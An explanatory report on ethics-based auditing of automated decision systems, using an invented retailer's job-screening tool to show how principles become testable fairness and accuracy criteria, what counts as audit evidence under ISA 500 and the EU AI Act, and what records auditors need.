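# Ethics-based auditing of AI systems: what auditors can show about data fairness, label quality and accuracy

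## What an ethics-based audit is and what counts as evidence

An ethics-based audit is a structured check of whether an organisation, or an AI system it uses, has acted in line with stated ethical principles. The practice borrows from financial accounting and security, where independent checks have a long history. It also borrows from software engineering, where computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on ways to confirm that programs meet predefined standards of function and reliability. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) trace ethics-based auditing back to at least 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues proposed the "auditing of algorithms" to address the ethical problems of automated decisions.

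Software now helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. More than 75 governments, companies and other bodies have published ethical guidelines for such systems, but these give developers little practical direction. In interviews, developers have said that ethics is important in principle but distant from their daily work. Audits are one proposed remedy, and by 2021 the accounting firms PwC and Deloitte, start-ups such as ORCAA and the volunteer organisation ForHumanity were developing tools to check clients' claims about their systems.

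Agreement on what the service consists of has been slower to develop. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the practical side of the field "muddled and imprecise". Mökander (2023), in a doctoral thesis also called *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, points out that without a shared understanding of the term, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a system has been audited, and the claim may give them a false sense of security.

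### Two definitions

Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process in which an auditor assesses an entity's present or past behaviour "for consistency with relevant principles or norms". The entity can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. The principles can come from a published set, such as the OECD's recommendation on AI, or the organisation can write its own. The process covers what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law. It does not guarantee good outcomes, and Mökander and colleagues say that an audit is not morally good in itself.

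Brown, Davidovic and Hasan start from harm instead. In *The algorithm audit* (2021), they define ethical audits as "assessments of the algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders", together with a search for the features or situations that cause the impact. A stakeholder is anyone whom the algorithm's use could affect. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki use moral philosophy to describe the contrast in their literature review, *Ethics-based AI auditing* (2024). They write that Mökander and colleagues look at duties and adherence to rules, while Brown and colleagues look at consequences.

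The choice changes what an auditor does. Brown and colleagues mention software that screens rental applications and rejects any that score below a cut-off. Suppose the letting company has published principles saying that it will tell applicants that software scores them and that it will not use race as an input. An auditor who checks for consistency with principles inspects the notices sent to applicants and the list of inputs, and passes the company if both match what it promised.

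An auditor who looks for harm starts with the people the software could hurt and what they could lose, such as a home, their privacy or equal treatment. The auditor asks how the company set the cut-off and whether it can justify it, then shifts it slightly to see how the change affects people from different social and economic groups. If a small rise in the cut-off shuts out poorer applicants far more often than others, that is a finding, even though the company has broken neither of its principles. A company can also breach a principle without harming anyone, for example by deleting applicants' files after seven months when it promised to do so after six.

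The gap narrows if the organisation adopts a principle against causing harm, because harm then becomes a breach. Still, an auditee (the organisation under audit) that picks its own principles can pick easy ones, and two competent auditors may weigh people's interests differently. The consistency definition is easier to use when deciding what counts as evidence, because it fixes in advance what has to be shown. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) treats a predefined baseline as part of what auditing means, and Laine and colleagues adopt the consistency definition for their review.

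### Kinds of audit

A process audit examines procedures and documents without testing the system itself. At the letting company, the auditor would read the policy on automated screening, staff training records and the minutes of the meeting that approved the cut-off. Such an audit can establish that the company required a bias test and that an employee signed it off, but not whether the software is biased. A technical audit examines or tests the system's data, code or outputs. It can measure the bias without showing whether anyone at the company is responsible for acting on it.

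Audits also differ in who carries them out. According to Laine and colleagues, internal auditors work with information from inside the organisation, while external auditors typically have only public information and the system's outputs, and may never see the training data. A company can, however, hire an outside firm and open its files to it. Much academic auditing is done without inside access. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed more than 500 articles and found 62 audits of algorithms, many of them on public platforms such as search engines and advertising systems. The researchers used methods that don't need the company's cooperation, such as running fake user accounts ("sock puppets"), copying results directly from websites or collecting them from volunteers.

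Mökander and colleagues require that an audit run independently of the auditee's regular chain of command, to reduce the risk of collusion and to make clear who answers for which failure. A government body, a contractor or a specially designated unit inside a large organisation can meet that condition. An organisation can also audit itself for purely internal purposes, whereas in certification a third party issues a document attesting to some status.

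Audits also differ in which part of the system they examine. Functionality audits examine why the system makes the decisions it does and why the organisation has it make them. Code audits review the source code. Impact audits investigate the type, severity and prevalence of the system's effects. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to combine all three, because most serious errors in automated systems result from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. Brown and colleagues give the example of a tool that scores loan applicants. Statistical bias in the tool may cause harm, but the way a loan officer uses the score may cause more, and a code review would miss this. Two technically identical algorithms can therefore receive very different audit results.

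### A tool that screens job applications

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A retailer receives thousands of applications a year for jobs in its shops. It uses a tool that reads each application and recommends whether to interview the applicant. A recruiter sees the recommendation and makes the final decision.

To build the tool, the retailer collected past applications that its recruiters had marked "suitable" or "unsuitable". That mark is the label, the answer recorded as correct for a case. The retailer used most of the applications as training data and held back 1,000 others as test data. A program worked out from the training data which features of an application go with which label. Testing on separate cases matters because a tool can do well on the applications it was trained on and badly on new ones.

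Each test case has a label and a recommendation, and each of these can be yes or no, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Labelled suitable (400) | Labelled unsuitable (600) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends an interview (390) | 300 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Tool does not recommend one (610) | 100 false negatives | 510 true negatives |

A false negative is a suitable applicant whom the tool passed over. A false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom it put forward. Later checks rely on three rates that come from this table:

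- The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the tool recommends: 390 out of 1,000, or 39%.
- Sensitivity is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool recommends: 300 out of 400, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool turns down: 510 out of 600, or 85%.

Raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity, and vice versa. Suppose the retailer lowers the score an applicant needs, and the tool now recommends 360 of the suitable applicants and 240 of the unsuitable ones. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 60%, and the selection rate rises to 60%. The tool scores applicants as it did before, but it now rejects fewer suitable applicants and recommends more unsuitable ones. Whether that change is acceptable is partly an ethical question.

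An auditor can calculate the selection rate from a list of applicants and recommendations, but sensitivity and specificity also require labels and are only as good as those labels. Here, "suitable" means that a recruiter once judged the applicant suitable. If the recruiters undervalued people with gaps in their careers, the tool can repeat that mistake and the auditor will count it as a correct answer.

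### From records to evidence

Suppose one of the retailer's stated principles is that it treats applicants of all ages fairly. Nobody could judge whether the retailer meets that principle as worded. A criterion is a requirement that an auditor can judge, such as "The tool recommends at least 70% of suitable applicants in every age group." The metric is the number or yes/no finding that determines whether the criterion is met, in this case sensitivity for each age group. A record is anything the retailer or its system keeps that an auditor can inspect, such as the file of test results. Audit evidence consists of the records, tests and statements on which the auditor bases a conclusion.

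A record is useful as evidence only if it contains the data the auditor needs. If the test file doesn't include ages, the auditor cannot calculate a metric that depends on age, however carefully the retailer kept the file. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" to mean the technical and organisational features of a system that make auditing possible. The contents of such files are a large part of auditability.

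International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out a test for whether the evidence in an audit of financial statements is good enough. It does not bind auditors of AI systems, but AI auditing had no established formal standards of its own when Laine and colleagues published their review in 2024, so ISA 500 is a useful model.

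Under ISA 500, evidence has to be sufficient and appropriate. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), defines sufficiency as the measure of the evidence's quantity and appropriateness as the measure of its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. An auditor is likely to need more evidence when the risk of a misstatement is higher, and may need less when the evidence is better. But more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, if ten managers all repeat that the tool "passed its tests", the other nine add little to what the first one said.

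Suppose the retailer claims that the tool's sensitivity is 75%. The auditor could hear this from the head of recruitment, read it in a test report, or recompute it from the 1,000 test cases by counting the outcomes and dividing 300 by 400. The recomputed figure is the strongest evidence, followed by the report and then the manager's statement. ISA 500 does not give this exact ranking, but it follows from two of the standard's generalisations: evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and documents are more reliable than oral accounts. A manager may misremember, or may want the number to be high. A report from the time of the test at least records what its writer claimed then, but the writer may have miscounted or used a different formula. An auditor who recomputes the figure does not have to trust the writer on either point. ISA 500 also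 warns that asking people is ordinarily not enough on its own to show that a material misstatement is absent or that a control works.

An auditor can recompute results in two ways. Recalculation checks the arithmetic in existing records. In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a procedure the auditee carried out, which here would mean running the 1,000 applications through the tool again. This can expose problems that recalculation cannot, such as a results file from an older version of the tool.

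The most important exception to this ranking for AI systems is that the auditee usually supplies the data. If the retailer removed 50 of the 100 false negatives from the file without telling the auditor, the auditor would divide 300 by 350 and report a sensitivity of about 86%, which would be wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. ISA 500 therefore requires auditors to evaluate whether information from the auditee is reliable enough for their purpose, including, where necessary, by obtaining evidence that it is accurate and complete. An accounts auditor can often ask a third party, such as a bank, to confirm a figure, but few outsiders have a copy of a hiring tool's test results.

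Reliable evidence can also be irrelevant. An accounts auditor who suspects unrecorded debts looks at unpaid invoices and later payments, because the list of recorded debts would not include them. Similarly, a log of the applications that the tool scored omits any that a faulty upload lost beforehand, so the auditor needs a separate count of the applications submitted, perhaps from the recruitment website.

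The standard is under revision. The IAASB opened a consultation in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (2026) that runs from August 5 to December 15, 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the fourth quarter of 2027. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the draft. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which the current text only requires them to consider. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability, and leaves auditors to judge which of them matter in each case. Information becomes audit evidence under the draft only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it, so the retailer's test file would not count as evidence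 until an auditor had checked where it came from and whether it was complete.

Missing information can also count as evidence. ISA 500 gives the example of managers who refuse to provide a statement the auditor has requested. If a retailer cannot produce its test file, that is evidence about its procedures, but not about how many suitable applicants its tool rejects.

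## Turning ethical principles into criteria that can be tested

Since 2020, researchers and governments have published several procedures for turning ethical principles into criteria an auditor can check. Depending on the procedure, the result is a set of documents, a score or a list of yes/no answers.

### What the main proposals ask auditors to collect

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an audit that a company's own employees carry out before a product launches. The auditors start from the company's published principles and treat each way of breaking one as a risk to investigate. They work through five stages:

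1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the intended use and write a social impact assessment, which describes whom the product could harm and how badly.
2. **Mapping.** They record who is building which part and interview those people. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists foreseeable failures and ranks them.
3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the developers have produced the expected documents, including a datasheet on the data and a "model card" on how the model performs for different groups.
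4. **Testing.** They try inputs that are likely to make the system fail, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write a report.

Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet for its training images shows a fairly even split between women (58%) and men (42%), but only 22% of the people pictured are over 46. Testing then finds that the booth works less well for some underrepresented groups, so the company risks violating its fairness principle. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces, or leave the automatic shutter off unless a customer turns it on. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a system must come to be acceptable, but they don't give a number.

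Brown and colleagues define an audit as a search for harm. In the scoring exercise they propose, the auditor lists the interests of the people the algorithm affects and assesses the algorithm on metrics such as bias, effectiveness and transparency. A matrix then shows how relevant each metric is to each interest. For a job applicant's interest in equal treatment, the algorithm's sensitivity for each age group is highly relevant, while its running speed is not. Some metrics have several parts. According to Laine and colleagues, Brown's team distinguishes between transparency about an algorithm's structure, how people use it and what data it collects. The matrix makes the auditor's priorities visible, but another auditor could fill it in differently.

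Two other proposals are closer to official use. In 2022, researchers at Oxford and Bologna published capAI, a procedure for checking a system against the EU's AI Act at every stage from design to retirement. They wrote it for the 2021 draft of the Act, so anyone using it now has to compare it with the final text and the 2026 amendments. Singapore's AI Verify combines process checks with technical tests. Singapore made the software open source in 2023, and in 2024 the foundation that maintains it added Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing large language models.

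Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, concentrated on a single principle, accountability. They reviewed 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, including AI Verify, and distilled them into eleven "process metrics" in three groups:

| Group | What the auditor looks for | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Defined roles; a governance committee; a stated tolerance for AI risk; staff training; assessments of competence | Job descriptions, contracts, committee and risk policies, training certificates, assessment reports |
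| Auditability | A documented history of the data, of the model and of the whole system, with logs; audits | Provenance records, logs, version histories, audit reports, certificates |
| Redress | Incident reporting and response; built-in redundancy | Incident files, a channel for user complaints, backup components |

Most of these metrics currently take a yes/no answer, which Xia and colleagues call an initial step. They add points to consider for each metric, such as whether a governance committee includes senior leaders and people from several disciplines. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in checklists because people may start answering them mechanically. They prefer to ask engineers to describe how they assess ethical risk.

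If the retailer has no incident file, the auditor has found a gap, but if it has one, the auditor still doesn't know whether anyone acted on the complaints in it. Training certificates have the same weakness, which the catalogue partly addresses with a separate metric for competence. An organisation can assess competence with exams and practical exercises.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act will legally require some of these checks for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that filters job applications, which is listed in Annex III. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", which includes a company that builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name. The retailer would therefore have to comply even though it doesn't sell its tool.

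Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must follow suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. Providers must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

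An auditor can check whether the retailer looked for bias in its training data and whether its instructions state an accuracy figure. But neither article specifies how many applicants over 50 a data set needs to be "sufficiently representative", or whether a sensitivity of 75% is "appropriate".

Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and a system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management at AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

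The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were missing. Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the dates for high-risk systems. The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Articles 10 and 15 will now apply to hiring tools and other Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only give Brussels more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

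In December 2026, an auditor can use the two articles as criteria if the retailer agrees, but cannot report a failure to meet them as a breach of the law.

### Which principles auditors choose

Working auditors concentrate on a few of the many principles that published frameworks cover. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people in seven countries between April and August 2022. The interviewees came from 23 organisations, of which 18 audited other companies and five had internal auditors. Their work focused mainly on bias, privacy and explainability.

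Interviewees mentioned regulation most often as a motive, followed by reputation. Clients often wanted tests that matched the laws they expected, above all the AI Act, and those laws emphasise technical risks. The auditors also spent most of their time with technical and governance staff and rarely consulted the public or vulnerable groups, who might have raised other concerns.

Schiff and colleagues found that both external and internal auditors broadly followed the five stages that Raji's team proposed. Their documents were less consistent, since auditors adapted them to each client and often did not produce the ones that Raji and colleagues recommend, such as a social impact assessment. One company in Spain had turned its five principles into 14 specific questions that a product must go through before launch. Auditors elsewhere complained that there were no clear standard tests even for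 common problems such as bias.

The study has limits. The researchers found interviewees through LinkedIn, company websites and their own contacts, and 34 of the 100 people they approached took part. All of them worked in the private sector. The interviews also predate the release of ChatGPT and the final text of the AI Act, so auditors' priorities may have changed since.

Laine and colleagues provide a comparison from almost the same moment, because their literature review covers 93 studies published before March 2022. They counted how many of the studies discussed each principle in connection with auditing:

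| Principle | Studies (of 93) |
|---|---|
| Justice and fairness | 83 |
| Transparency | 54 |
| Avoiding harm | 41 |
| Responsibility | 39 |
| Privacy | 25 |
| Trust | 22 |
| Doing good | 20 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 13 |
| Sustainability, dignity, solidarity | 0 |

(Their text differs from their table by one study for some principles.)

Fairness ranks first in both the literature and the interviews, and explainability, which Laine and colleagues count under transparency, ranks high in both. Privacy is a leading concern for the auditors but appears in only about a quarter of the studies, perhaps because companies already had to comply with data protection law. Studies were counted if they discussed a principle, even if they didn't test anything against it. Laine and colleagues describe autonomy as an underlying principle "rather than an audited criterion", and doing good as a general goal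 of auditing.

They suggest that the literature ignores sustainability and solidarity because it focuses on harm to individuals and particular social groups. Some principles may also be neglected because they are hard to measure. An auditor can compare error rates for two age groups in a spreadsheet, but there is no comparable calculation for dignity. A retailer that asked for a typical audit in 2022 would probably have learned something about bias but nothing about whether applicants found the process degrading.

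### One principle, translated in full

To test the principle "the tool treats applicants fairly", the auditor first has to decide what "fairly" means. It could mean that applicants can challenge a rejection, that similar applicants receive similar recommendations, or that suitable applicants have a similar chance of being recommended whichever group they belong to. Laine and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. Suppose the auditor is most concerned that the tool passes over suitable older applicants. The other meanings may matter too, but each would need its own criterion.

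The auditor then fixes four things:

- **Population:** people who applied for jobs in the retailer's shops through its website. This leaves out applicants for office jobs and anyone who gave up halfway through the form.
- **Period:** January 1 to December 31, 2025. Without fixed dates, the retailer could answer a bad result by pointing to a better month.
- **Metric:** sensitivity, calculated separately for three age groups.
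- **Threshold:** at least 70% in every group.

The principle is now a testable claim: "Among 2025 applicants for shop jobs whom a recruiter marked as suitable, the tool recommends at least 70% of each age group (under 30, 30 to 49, and 50 or over)."

The record that could refute it is the results file for the retailer's 1,000 test applications. For each applicant, the file must contain the label, the recommendation and the applicant's age, and it must identify the version of the tool. The test applications must also be a random selection from those received in 2025. If the retailer picked them by hand, the result may not hold for other applicants. Suppose the file meets these conditions and the 400 suitable applicants divide as follows:

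| Age group | Labelled suitable | Recommended | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 160 | 128 | 80% |
| 30 to 49 | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| 50 or over | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| All | 400 | 300 | 75% |

The tool falls short for the oldest group, recommending 52 of those 80 applicants when it needed to recommend 56. The overall figure of 75% does not show this. The tool could not have failed the original principle in the same way, because the retailer could always have said it meant fairness in some other sense.

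However, four applicants is a narrow margin. If the tool would recommend exactly 70% of all suitable applicants aged 50 or over, a random sample of 80 would still contain 52 or fewer recommendations about one time in five. The criterion should therefore specify whether the threshold applies only to the test cases or to all applicants in 2025. If it applies to all applicants, the auditor needs a larger sample of applicants aged 50 or over to draw a firm conclusion.

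### Choosing the threshold

The auditor can't derive the 70% threshold from the data. With a threshold of 65%, the tool would pass for every age group. With 75% it would fail only for the oldest group, and with 80% for two of the three. The auditor could also set a limit on the gap between groups. The largest gap here is 15 percentage points, so the tool would pass a limit of 20 points and fail a limit of 10.

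Whoever picks the threshold can therefore decide the result. In the audits that Schiff and colleagues studied, the client usually picked it. Some auditors built alternative models to reduce bias or improve performance, but they let the client choose which models and thresholds to use. Laws often set no threshold either. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires employers to publish impact ratios but doesn't set a minimum ratio.

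One way to justify a threshold is to compare the consequences of different mistakes. When the retailer in the earlier example lowered the required score, it gained 60 suitable candidates and 150 unsuitable ones, or 2.5 unsuitable candidates for every suitable one. A recruiter may consider that a waste of time, but an applicant who would otherwise have missed an interview may think the lower score is justified.

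Raji and colleagues give another example with higher stakes, a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false positive may contribute to separating a family that could have recovered, and a false negative may leave a child in danger. They argue that nobody can choose between these errors without stating the values behind the choice.

The auditor can at least make it harder to choose a threshold that suits the result. The retailer should set the threshold before anyone calculates the metric, and should record who chose it and why. This record would fit well in the written risk tolerance document from Xia and colleagues' catalogue. If the document is dated after the test, the auditor should report that.

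Thresholds and metrics also need review. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that the field was changing so quickly that she couldn't simply reuse the previous year's metrics when she returned to a system. If the retailer changes its metric, it should also calculate the old one for at least one more audit, so that auditors can tell whether the tool improved or only the measurement changed.

### Do metrics reduce ethics to numbers?

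Some researchers object that this approach treats a social question as a technical one. Raji and colleagues cite the argument that fairness has no meaning as a property of technology apart from its social setting. The retailer's 65% figure doesn't show whether its job advertisements reached older people or whether managers treat older staff badly. The tool could reach 70% in every age group even if both problems existed.

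Some auditors have similar doubts. One in Canada told Schiff and colleagues that he had planned to define fairness, measure it and sort systems into fair and unfair ones, but abandoned the idea after reading more about the subject. Another, in the United States, warned of a "false illusion that we can engineer our way out of these problems". The narrow range of principles in the interviews supports the objection, since auditors who rely on what they can measure may stop looking for anything else.

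Defenders of metrics reply that a number should start a discussion rather than settle it. Raji and colleagues take roughly this position. They include metrics in their audit but say metrics should not become ends in themselves, and they want auditors to use interviews to find what the measurements miss. A report that the tool passed over 28 of 80 suitable applicants aged 50 or over gives people more to discuss than a statement from the head of recruitment that the company values fairness. They can ask what those 28 had in common and whether the retailer should keep using the tool in the meantime. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that the success of a project lay in forcing data scientists to talk to other teams and explain their work in terms compliance staff and managers could understand.

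This reply is convincing only if the discussion takes place and includes the right people. The auditors in Schiff's study seldom involved anyone from outside the company, so the people who discussed a result had often set the threshold themselves. Companies can also stop discussing a result once the tool passes. If the tool had recommended 57 of the 80 older applicants, or 71%, the retailer might never have looked at the other 23.

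Metrics are therefore a reasonable basis for a finding about a specific claim, but a poor one for calling a system "ethical". When a principle is hard to measure, auditors can still test whether certain procedures were followed. For example, an auditor can't calculate whether the retailer respects applicants' dignity, but can check whether every rejected applicant who asked for an explanation received one from a person.

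### Criteria for the retailer

The auditor can translate the retailer's other commitments in the same way. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the retailer would have to justify each one. All the claims concern applications for shop jobs in 2025.

| Metric | Claim | Record needed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity by age group | The tool recommends at least 70% of suitable applicants in each age group | Test results with age, label, recommendation and tool version | Run the test applications through the tool again and calculate sensitivity for each group |
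| Share of applicants aged 50 or over in the training data | This share is within 3 percentage points of their share of all applicants | Training file with ages; the website's count of applicants by age | Calculate both shares and compare them |
| Agreement between recruiters on labels | Two recruiters give the same label to at least 85% of applications | Original labels; new labels for a random sample | Have a second recruiter label the sample without seeing the first label, then count the matches |
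| Accuracy | The tool's recommendation matches the label in at least 80% of test cases | Test results; the list of all applications held back for testing | Check that no case is missing, then count the matches |
| Replies to requests for an explanation (yes/no) | A member of staff answered every request within 30 days | Incoming messages; copies of replies with dates and names | Trace every request from the inbox to a reply |
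| Deletion of old applications (yes/no) | The retailer deleted every unsuccessful application within six months of the decision | Decision dates; the live database and its backups | Search for applications that should no longer exist |

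## Obtaining records and access to the system

Every criterion for the retailer's tool depends on a record, so the auditor has to request those records. The request should also cover details the criteria don't mention, such as which other systems the retailer uses and which companies supplied parts of them. Some of the records will probably not exist. An auditor who knows how to recognize missing records can spot them early and decide whether to test the tool directly instead.

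### What to request

The request starts with an inventory of every automated system the organisation uses, including each system's purpose, owner and supplier. An auditor uses it to check that the audit covers the systems that matter most. Suppose the retailer lists only its tool for shop jobs, but its invoices include a licence for software that ranks office applicants. The inventory is incomplete, and other systems may be missing too.

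Public bodies have struggled to compile such lists even when required to. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 20 federal agencies' AI inventories for the 2022 fiscal year and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two of the inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The US Small Business Administration published none of its required inventories from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

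The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public Algorithm Register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems, and they had an incentive to classify systems as low risk. Auditors should therefore be wary of inventories in which departments rate their own systems.

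The auditor next asks for the data lineage, the record of where the data came from and what people and programs did to it. With it, the auditor can check that none of the 1,000 test applications was also in the training data, and that nobody dropped a group of applicants from the data. Gaps often show up as totals that don't match. If the website received 9,000 applications and the training and test files contain 7,500 in total, someone at the retailer should be able to explain what happened to the other 1,500.

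Annotation files record who labelled each application, when, and under what instructions. If the retailer can produce only a column of "suitable" and "unsuitable" marks, the auditor can't tell whether one recruiter or twenty made the judgements. *Can AI be Auditable?* warns of poor labelling practices, especially in data sets from outside vendors.

The auditor should ask for the test scores and the material behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, lists the test data, the scoring rules, a description of the method and logs of the model's outputs. An auditor can use these to recompute a result. If the retailer provides only a percentage on a slide, that suggests it never kept the details or doesn't want to share them.

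Decision logs cover what happened after launch. For each application, a good log contains the tool's recommendation, the version that made it and the recruiter's decision, so the auditor can see how often recruiters overrule the tool. If they accept 99% of its rejections, the retailer's claim that a person makes the final decision means little. A retailer without a log may still have a list of the people it interviewed, but it can't recover the recommendations its recruiters saw by running old applications through today's version of the tool.

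A long log can also lack a field the auditor needs. New York City's hiring law requires yearly bias audits, normally based on data from a tool's actual use. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules don't allow auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex, so anyone who didn't state it is left out of that part of the analysis. If too few applicants remain, the auditor can use test data instead, but the published summary has to explain why. Running made-up applications through the tool also requires permission.

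The last item is contracts with suppliers. The retailer built its own tool, but it may have bought a component, such as software that converts uploaded CVs into text. The contract shows whether the supplier agreed to share test results, announce updates and let an auditor inspect its work, but not whether it has done so. If the contract has no such terms, the retailer can only pass on the auditor's questions, which the supplier may not answer.

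### The AstraZeneca audit

Few published studies describe what happens when auditors make such requests inside a large company. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed one audit at AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees. The company uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects.

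In November 2020, AstraZeneca's board published principles for its use of data and AI, including fairness, transparency and accountability. The company turned them into more concrete commitments in a compliance document. In the last quarter of 2021, it hired an outside firm to check how far the business had adopted them.

Mökander and Floridi observed AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through the audit. They joined online meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once. The company funded Mökander's doctoral research through a studentship. The researchers acknowledge that such an arrangement can create pressure to report what a company wants to hear, and say they made their independence clear from the start.

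The auditors examined governance across the company and looked more closely at selected projects. They relied on interviews and samples of documents for both. They asked staff open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, rather than working through a yes/no checklist.

Selecting the projects was difficult because AstraZeneca had no inventory of its AI systems, and its staff disagreed about what counted as AI. The company's internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would leave risks unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians objected to new rules for methods they had used for years, and one insisted that the team did large-scale analytics, not AI.

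AstraZeneca settled on a list of examples instead of a definition. A routine statistical test during data analysis was out of scope, but an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial was in scope. The examples helped staff classify their own systems, but nobody could derive a complete inventory from them, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select the projects to examine. A manager could have left out a troubled project, although Mökander and Floridi don't report that anyone did.

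The compliance document called for robust, inclusive data sets, so the auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their training data. For systems bought from outside suppliers, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the supplier's data or internal processes. One participant in an audit meeting had asked an outside partner for its training data but had not received it, and told the auditors to ask the partner themselves.

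The auditors did not review any source code, data sets or model outputs in detail. One participant wondered what a discussion of assumptions and documentation had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi partly defend the approach because an audit of procedures requires less confidential information and can improve how a company builds its future systems. However, they conclude that such an audit can verify claims about a company's quality management but not about its systems' effects.

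A model's behaviour with real data determines whether it makes worse predictions for some patients, and this behaviour can change as the model learns or as doctors use it differently. Nobody measured that behaviour during the audit.

Even without technical tests, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. About four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 putting AI governance in place. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, but people in parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived.

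This is a single case, and AstraZeneca had an interest in how it was portrayed. Its funding is a better reason to doubt the favourable findings, such as the audit's value in prompting change, than the unfavourable ones. A sponsor is unlikely to have wanted the researchers to report that the company had no inventory and that nobody tested its models.

### Records that suppliers hold

Missing supplier records are a problem well beyond AstraZeneca. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on "system integration audits", which examine how the parts of a system work with each other and with the people who use them. At the retailer, an auditor would follow an application from the website through the text-conversion software and the scoring program to the recruiter's screen. If the conversion software drops the second page of a CV, the applicant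 may lose an interview even though the scoring program works as designed.

Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on ethics-based audits. Only about a quarter involved outside vendors, who helped with the audit trail but did not lead the work. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, which the researchers link to limited access to data sets and model details. Developers took part in 47% of the audits, often because they had access. But if developers audit a system they built, the auditor and the auditee are effectively the same.

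Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method without applying an existing one. The percentages therefore better reflect how researchers design these audits than how companies conduct them.

Mökander and Floridi want companies to deal with the problem before they buy, by adding ethical criteria to their procurement rules and contracts. They warn that if a company holds the systems it buys to a lower standard than those it builds, its staff may outsource the risky projects. A useful clause for the retailer would require the supplier to describe its training data, provide test results for each new version and answer an auditor's questions. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause from a large software company. In that case, the retailer can choose another supplier, or the auditor can test the component from outside and report what remains unknown.

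### What data teams can produce

Records also go missing inside companies. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU about how they keep data accurate, traceable and lawful. Ten worked with data or machine learning in fields such as banking, health and retail, and four had legal and compliance roles in the audit industry. The interviews took place between April and December 2025 and lasted about an hour each.

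Wang and colleagues asked participants about their own work and then presented three short scenarios: a model that performed badly for some groups, a promising data set of unclear origin, and an approaching audit. The scenarios were hypothetical so that participants could speak frankly without criticising their employers.

Faced with the audit scenario, participants said they could provide accuracy checks, basic lineage and examples of bias tests. Many admitted they would struggle to produce the full documentation that EU law requires. They had no continuous record from data collection to model deployment. One engineer could only show "what we tested last month".

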